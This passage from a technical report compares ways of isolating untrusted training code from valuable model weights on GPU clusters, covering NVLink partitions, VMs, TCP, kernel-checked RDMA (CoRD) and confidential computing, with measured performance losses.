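The boundary is an NVLink partition, a set of GPUs that the NVLink switches allow to communicate with each other. Control software on the switches, outside the guests, sets up the partition. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* describes partitioning as hardware isolation. Each partition has its own data paths, and a GPU can belong to only one partition at a time. GPUs in different partitions can't exchange data over NVLink, even if they are in the same rack.

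By default, all 72 GPUs are in a single partition. To divide a rack in two, an administrator deletes this partition, creates two new ones, assigns 36 GPUs to each and resets the GPUs. On Azure's layout, each half would contain nine VMs. The change interrupts running jobs, so an operator can't conveniently repartition the rack for every short experiment. Each job could also reach only half as many GPUs over NVLink.

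NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning* explains that GPUs in different servers can share memory within a partition. IMEX, NVIDIA's software for sharing GPU memory between servers, can still give jobs in the same partition some separation, which NVIDIA describes as driver-level isolation. That is probably enough for jobs that trust each other. In a VM with a passed-through GPU, however, the driver runs inside the guest, where an attacker with administrator rights could change it.

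NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* describes the default partition as suitable for most cases unless a workload has strong security requirements. Untrusted code in the same rack as valuable weights is surely such a case, and that code should have its own NVLink partition or run in another rack. Nebius' 72-GPU benchmark results probably came from undivided racks, since the jobs used every GPU. The results therefore measure the overhead of VMs that share an NVLink network with no NVLink boundary between them.

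An NVLink partition covers only NVLink. A rack may also have InfiniBand, Ethernet and shared storage, and the operator has to set the same boundary on each. A GPU that has just left a trusted job could also keep its old connections. NVIDIA's software for managing these networks compares the actual NVLink partitions with the intended ones every 60 seconds by default. It doesn't report a customer's server as deleted until every network has removed it, which should prevent the next user from inheriting access.

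### How much is the boundary worth?

The argument for the VM is that it limits how far a compromise can spread. Much malicious code has no particular target, and a poisoned library that looks for passwords on any machine may have no way to escape a VM. Even a more capable attacker would need a second flaw to get from the guest to the host, which holds the filters, the adapter's settings and the controls for other VMs. The operator can also delete a compromised guest and start a clean one, whereas on bare metal the attacker may have changed the server's firmware. If a developer runs each project in its own VMs and network partitions, a compromised experiment need not expose the main model.

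A sceptic would answer that the VM contains too much software and that its boundary is too easy to breach. The guest runs an operating system, GPU drivers, NCCL, PyTorch and the training code, and a flaw in any of these could expose the weights even if the attacker never escaped the VM. Isolation also depends on the hypervisor and on the firmware of the GPUs, adapters and switches. A state could spend years looking for flaws in these parts, tamper with hardware before delivery or recruit someone who administers the hosts.

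Experience on Vela partly supports the sceptic. Mohan and colleagues say that production systems typically run older, stable software, which is why Vela still had the interrupt bug after it was fixed in newer versions of Linux. Known security flaws can remain on production hosts for the same reason unless someone applies the fixes to the older software. Attackers may also find faults in servers whose makers haven't tested them with virtualisation.

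Both arguments are sound, and which matters more depends on the layout. In the shared layout, a state that gets its code into the training software can read the weights without breaking the hypervisor. It then only has to get them past the network limits, so those limits provide most of the protection. Running the job in a VM makes those limits harder to remove, which may well be worth a few per cent of training time, but it isn't a reason to treat the code inside as safe.

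In the split layout, the attacker has to cross the VM boundary, so flaws in passed-through devices become much more important. If the untrusted script only sends requests to reviewed training software, the developer can leave the GPU and RDMA adapter out of its VM. An experiment that trains its own model needs these devices, but the developer could run it on separate physical servers, so that an attacker who escaped from the VM would reach a host without any protected weights.

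## What would stricter control of the network path cost?

Passthrough keeps training in VMs fast, but it also prevents the host from inspecting individual messages. A developer who wants to check or limit those messages has to put trusted software back into the network path. The oldest way to do this is ordinary TCP networking, in which an operating system handles the traffic.

### TCP instead of RDMA

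On 1,024 of Vela's GPUs, TCP reached only about a fifth of GPUDirect RDMA's all-reduce throughput, and plain RoCE reached about half. The slowdown in training was smaller. When Mohan and colleagues trained four language models with 330 million to 40 billion parameters on 32 and 256 GPUs, training was only about twice as fast with GPUDirect RDMA as with TCP.

In one case, TCP was nearly as fast as GPUDirect RDMA. The team trained T5 11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters, on 256 GPUs with fully sharded training, and varied the batch size (the number of examples in each step). Only GPUDirect RDMA gave good throughput at a batch size of 1, but TCP reached about 92 per cent of its speed at a batch size of 32.

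Overlap explains most of this. In fully sharded training, the amount of data that GPUs exchange in a step depends on the size of the model, while the amount of computation grows with the batch. Suppose that computation takes 0.1 seconds per example, and that communication takes 0.4 seconds with GPUDirect RDMA and 2 seconds with TCP. If all the communication can overlap with computation, each step takes as long as the slower of the two:

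| Batch size | Computation | Step with GPUDirect RDMA | Step with TCP | Relative speed with TCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 0.4 s | 2.0 s | 20% |
| 8 | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 2.0 s | 40% |
| 32 | 3.2 s | 3.2 s | 3.2 s | 100% |

Real jobs can't overlap all their communication with computation, which is probably why T5 11B still lost 8 per cent at the largest batch size. BERT-Large shows the same limit. Over a TCP network that delivered about 6 GB/s, 128 GPUs trained it at about 77 per cent of single-server efficiency, although most of the communication ran alongside computation.

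A developer can't keep raising the batch size to compensate for a slow network. Larger batches need more GPU memory, and beyond some point the extra examples in each step improve the model less. If the total batch size stays the same, moving a job from 256 GPUs to 1,024 leaves each GPU with a quarter of the examples, and so much less computation to overlap with communication. The 92 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to the largest training runs.

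### Virtual adapters on H100 servers

Faster GPUs also leave less time to hide communication. In October 2025, Red Hat, which sells the container platform OpenShift, published tests of several networks between VMs in IBM's cloud. Its engineers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Granite model using fully sharded training on two VMs with eight H100s each. One VM processed 21.34 samples per second, so two could ideally process 42.68.

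| Network between the VMs | Link speed | Samples per second | Share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShift's default network | Not fixed | 3.46 | 8% |
| Virtual adapter | 200 Gb/s | 12.28 | 29% |
| SR-IOV virtual function | 400 Gb/s | 40.36 | 95% |
| SR-IOV virtual function with RDMA | 400 Gb/s | 40.58 | 95% |

The default network uses software to wrap each packet in another packet. The virtual adapter uses virtio, so the hypervisor handles its traffic. With either one, two VMs trained more slowly than a single VM. Switching from the virtual adapter to SR-IOV made training 3.3 times as fast, and RDMA added only another 0.5 per cent.

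SR-IOV had twice the link speed in these tests, which can at most double the speed of a job. At least a factor of 1.6 of the speedup must have come from something else, most likely the hypervisor's processing of the virtual adapter's packets.

RDMA added so little because SR-IOV alone had already brought the job to 95 per cent of the ideal. Hybrid sharding, in which each group of GPUs holds a complete copy of the model, may also have limited RDMA's benefit. An example configuration in the post uses it. If the H100 runs did too, with one copy per server, the GPUs collected the parameters over NVLink and sent only gradients across the network. Red Hat expects RDMA to matter more for larger models.

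Virtual adapters were good enough on slower GPUs. Two VMs with two L40S GPUs each reached 98 per cent of the ideal speed, and eight VMs reached 78 per cent. A single L40S VM processed 2.04 samples per second, about a tenth of the H100 VM's rate, so its GPUs took far longer to compute and network transfers had more time to finish.

But TCP doesn't by itself give the host more control. In IBM's VMs and in Red Hat's SR-IOV tests, the guest's own kernel handled the TCP traffic, and an attacker with administrator rights in the guest controls that kernel. Of the H100 set-ups with a dedicated adapter, only the virtual one kept the hypervisor's software in the data path. Its result is the closest published figure for training under the host's control, but Red Hat wasn't testing a security design, and an optimised filter on the host might do much better.

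Inspecting packets on the host also may not be very useful, because fully sharded training legitimately sends weights over the network, and a filter for weights would flag that traffic too. Rules in the adapter's hardware can already restrict where the traffic goes while barely slowing it.

### RDMA through the kernel

TCP is slow partly because it involves the kernel. It also copies the data, and the kernel does much of the work of splitting messages into packets and tracking them. In *CoRD* (2025), Planeta, Bierbaum and colleagues tested a design that puts the kernel back in the data path but otherwise leaves RDMA unchanged.

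In ordinary RDMA, a program writes each work request into the adapter's queue and rings the doorbell itself. CoRD changes this sequence:

1. The program calls the usual RDMA functions, but a modified driver passes each request to the kernel.
2. The kernel applies its policy, for example a limit on how much the program may send.
3. If the policy allows the request, the kernel's own driver hands it to the adapter.
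4. The adapter reads the data directly from the program's memory and sends it, as in ordinary RDMA.

The kernel handles a short description of each message but never copies its contents. Programs still poll for completed transfers, but each poll now goes through the kernel too. Existing programs need no changes, and the researchers added or modified only about 270 lines in the drivers.

Researchers built a rate limiter and a monitor that counts the bytes each process sends. In one test, 18 processes shared a 100 Gb/s link, and the kernel limited nine of them to 4 Gb/s each and the other nine to 6 Gb/s each. The rate limiter added about 0.3 microseconds per message even when no limit applied.

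None of the tests used GPUs. One system had eight bare-metal servers in Oracle's cloud with 100 Gb/s RoCE, and the other had two Azure VMs with 200 Gb/s InfiniBand. The programs used MPI.

On the Oracle servers, CoRD added between 1.0 and 1.9 microseconds to each message, whatever its size, which roughly doubled the latency of the smallest messages. Throughput fell from 98 Gb/s to 43 or less with 4 KB messages, but was back at 98 with 32 KB messages. With 288 processes, most collective operations took about twice as long for one-byte messages, but the difference nearly disappeared from 16 KB upwards.

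Whole programs slowed down less. On Azure, a standard set of supercomputing benchmarks ran at almost the same speed with CoRD as without it. On the Oracle servers, the team ran Gromacs, a molecular simulation program that is very sensitive to latency. With CoRD, three of the four runs took 0.7 to 3.7 per cent longer, and the fourth took 31 per cent longer. That fourth run simulated a small problem in 18 seconds and sent about four million packets per second from each server. Over TCP, it took almost four times as long as with ordinary RDMA.

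These losses are probably higher than they would be in normal use, because the researchers had turned off shared memory between processes on the same server, which sent extra messages over the network.

The bandwidth results are encouraging for large GPU transfers, because NCCL can send data in messages much larger than 32 KB. A 400 Gb/s adapter running at full rate sends about 95,000 messages of 512 KB per second. At one microsecond per message, the kernel's work would use roughly a tenth of one processor core.

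Delay is the bigger worry. By the ring formula, an extra 1.0 to 1.9 microseconds per hop would lengthen a 64 MB all-reduce on 1,024 GPUs by 12 to 22 per cent, and a 2 GB all-reduce by 1 to 2 per cent. The real increase should be smaller, because only one hop in eight uses the network when the ring passes through all eight GPUs of a server before moving on. But Planeta and colleagues expect CoRD to perform much worse on hundreds of servers in a leading supercomputer, and nobody seems to have tested it with NCCL at any scale.

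Some training software would also bypass the check, because transfers that GPUs start themselves, as with DeepEP, never pass through the operating system's kernel. A developer who relied on CoRD would have to forbid such transfers, and mixture-of-experts models would lose some of the speed they gain from them.

CoRD also has the same weakness as TCP inside a VM, because the guest's own kernel applies the policy. CoRD can restrain a malicious library that runs without administrator rights, but an attacker who gains those rights can switch the policy off. To prevent that, the hypervisor would have to intercept each request. Leaving the guest and returning to it normally takes longer than a call to the guest's kernel, so intercepting requests this way would probably add at least as much overhead as CoRD does.

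### Why encrypted VMs can't use the direct path

All of these designs trust the host. A developer who doesn't, for example because someone at the cloud provider might copy the weights, can use confidential computing, which encrypts the VM's memory with keys that the host never receives. The draft SL5 standard calls for similar protection in accelerators. Confidential computing doesn't restrict what the guest sends, so it wouldn't stop malicious code in the training job from sending out the weights.

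The processor protects the VM through Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The GPU has its own confidential mode, and the guest can request signed evidence of the GPU's identity and firmware before using it.

This protection creates a problem for devices, because the processor blocks them from a confidential VM's private memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the usual solution, a bounce buffer. This is a region of main memory that the host and the devices can all read, so the guest and the GPU put only encrypted data in it. To send data to a GPU in another server, the confidential VM has to use a much longer route than GPUDirect RDMA:

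1. The sending GPU encrypts the data and writes it into a bounce buffer.
2. The guest's processor decrypts the data into its private memory.
3. The guest copies the data into memory that the network adapter can read, and encrypts it again if it doesn't trust the network.
4. The adapter sends the data, and the other server carries out the same steps in reverse.

GPUDirect RDMA can't shorten this route, because the adapter is outside the protected boundary and doesn't have the GPU's key. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that turning on the GPU's confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and they didn't measure transfers between servers.

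Their tests on one server still give a rough idea of the loss. Data moved between the processor and a B200 at about 10 GB/s, because only one processor core at a time handled the encryption for each GPU. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports 15 GB/s on a B300 with ordinary memory, but only 4 to 11 GB/s with pinned memory, which is normally faster.

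If the processor-to-GPU link were the only bottleneck, its 10 to 15 GB/s would limit communication to 20 to 30 per cent of a 400 Gb/s adapter's speed. A job that spends 20 per cent of each step on exposed communication would take about 47 to 80 per cent longer. This extrapolation is probably optimistic, because a GPU in an all-reduce sends and receives at the same time, the guest may have to encrypt the data a second time for the network, and communication that used to overlap with computation might take too long to overlap fully.

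### Measured losses on a single server

No one seems to have published measurements of confidential training across several servers. The available training results all come from single servers, where GPUs communicate over NVLink and most of their traffic avoids the bounce buffers.

Asad and Grunseid trained two models on eight B200s, with and without the confidential mode. Both set-ups were VMs on the same server, so the losses don't include any slowdown from ordinary virtualisation. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, a company that runs models in confidential VMs. They fine-tuned models on eight H200s and eight B300s, testing both full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

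| Source | GPUs | Job | Increase in training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Dense model, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | The same model, 8-bit | 24% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 11% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 48% |
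| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 27% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 42% |

Verma and Drean report throughput losses of 18 to 32 per cent, which correspond to the longer times in the table. They ran each test once per mode and took the median speed, typically over 80 to 100 steps.

The GPUs' arithmetic hardly slowed down. The slowdown came from starting work on the GPUs and moving data between them. On the B300, starting one GPU operation took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4. LoRA does less computation per step but still has to start many operations, so the extra time is a larger share of the step. Recording the operations as a CUDA graph avoids much of this overhead.

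Asad and Grunseid attribute their training slowdowns entirely to encrypted communication between GPUs. On four B200s, they measured all-reduce throughput of 156 GB/s in confidential mode and 185 GB/s without it, a drop of 16 per cent, although their table gives 10. If lower throughput were the only cause, the dense 16-bit job would have had to spend about 71 per cent of each step on exposed communication to become 13 per cent slower. Some of the slowdown therefore probably has another cause.

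One possible cost is a fixed delay. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange between Blackwell GPUs. Encrypting the link can't explain this, because the delay was almost as long on Hopper, the H200's generation, where NVLink traffic is unencrypted. They suspect that set-up work in the GPU's firmware causes the delay.

Another candidate is the NVLink switch. In an ordinary server, the switch can add up gradients as they pass through. In confidential mode on Blackwell, the switch is outside the protected boundary and can't read the data, so the GPUs have to add the gradients themselves.

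*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger slowdowns, but from an emulation. NVIDIA hadn't released the drivers the researchers needed, so they wrote their own code to encrypt traffic between GPUs. On four GPUs, training steps took 8.7 times as long on average and almost 42 times as long for GPT-2 XL. The later tests on real hardware show far smaller slowdowns, so the emulation's figures don't describe NVIDIA's product.

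The emulation does illustrate how encrypting many separate messages slows training. Lee and colleagues enlarged the gradient buckets for GPT-2 XL so that each step needed 9 exchanges instead of 145. The step then took about three times as long as without encryption, down from 42 times.

### Inference results and TDISP

Companies often advertise much lower losses for confidential computing, but those figures usually come from inference, which means running a finished model. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1 to 3 per cent in inference with well-tuned software, and NVIDIA describes the overhead in its own tests on B300 servers as minimal.

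Other inference tests found larger slowdowns. Yin and Wang (2026) report 13 to 27 per cent lower throughput on Blackwell GPUs in *The Serialized Bridge*, even though matrix multiplication on a B300 ran at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. Verma and Drean used software that NVIDIA hadn't adapted and saw the delay between tokens more than double when the server handled one request at a time.

Even the good inference results are weak evidence about training across servers. A server generating text moves only a few kilobytes between processor and GPU for each token, while a training job without GPUDirect RDMA has to move gigabytes of gradients through the same slow link.

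The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is meant to remove the bounce buffers. It lets a confidential VM check a device and then admit it to the protected boundary. A related standard, IDE, encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware, so the device can access the VM's private memory without the processor encrypting and copying every byte. The processor and the GPU must both support this, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through.

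For training across servers, the network adapter must also support TDISP. Asad and Grunseid expect GPUDirect RDMA could then work inside the boundary, but in June 2026 their system didn't yet have the hardware and driver support. An adapter inside the boundary could presumably read unencrypted gradients and weights, so the developer would have to trust its firmware. The adapter or the GPU would also have to encrypt data before it reached an untrusted network.

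Newer racks may reduce the problem by keeping more traffic on NVLink. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts traffic across 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the NVLink network that joins them. This product description doesn't include a speed measurement, and a job on thousands of GPUs would still have to send data between racks.

### The designs compared

The table starts with the designs that check the guest's traffic least. Confidential VMs come last because they protect the guest from the host and add no check on what the guest sends. The losses are measured against different baselines, so they can't be added directly.

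| Design | Check or protection | Test and baseline | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual function with GPUDirect RDMA | The IOMMU checks addresses and the adapter applies network rules | Mohan and colleagues: training on 32 A100s, against bare metal | Up to about 5% |
| Stellar | Host software also checks each connection and memory registration | Lu and colleagues: training on 256 GPUs, against containers without a hypervisor | Nearly none |
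| TCP over a virtual function | The guest's kernel handles the traffic | Mohan and colleagues: T5 11B on 256 A100s, against GPUDirect RDMA | 8% lower speed at batch size 32; about half the speed in other training tests |
| CoRD | The kernel, which is the guest's in a VM, checks each RDMA operation | Planeta and colleagues: programs without GPUs on 2 to 8 machines, against ordinary RDMA | From almost nothing to 31% more time |
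| Virtual adapter | The hypervisor handles the traffic and could filter it | Red Hat: training on 16 H100s, against a virtual function with twice the link speed | 70% lower speed |
| Confidential VM on one server | Encryption keeps the host from reading the guest's data | Asad and Grunseid; Verma and Drean: training on 8 GPUs, against the same system without confidential mode | 11–48% more time |
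| Confidential VM across servers, with bounce buffers | The same, with GPU traffic passing through main memory | No measurement found | Perhaps 47–80% more time or worse, if 20% of the step is exposed communication |
| Confidential VM across servers, with TDISP | The same, and the guest verifies each device before admitting it | No measurement found | Unknown |
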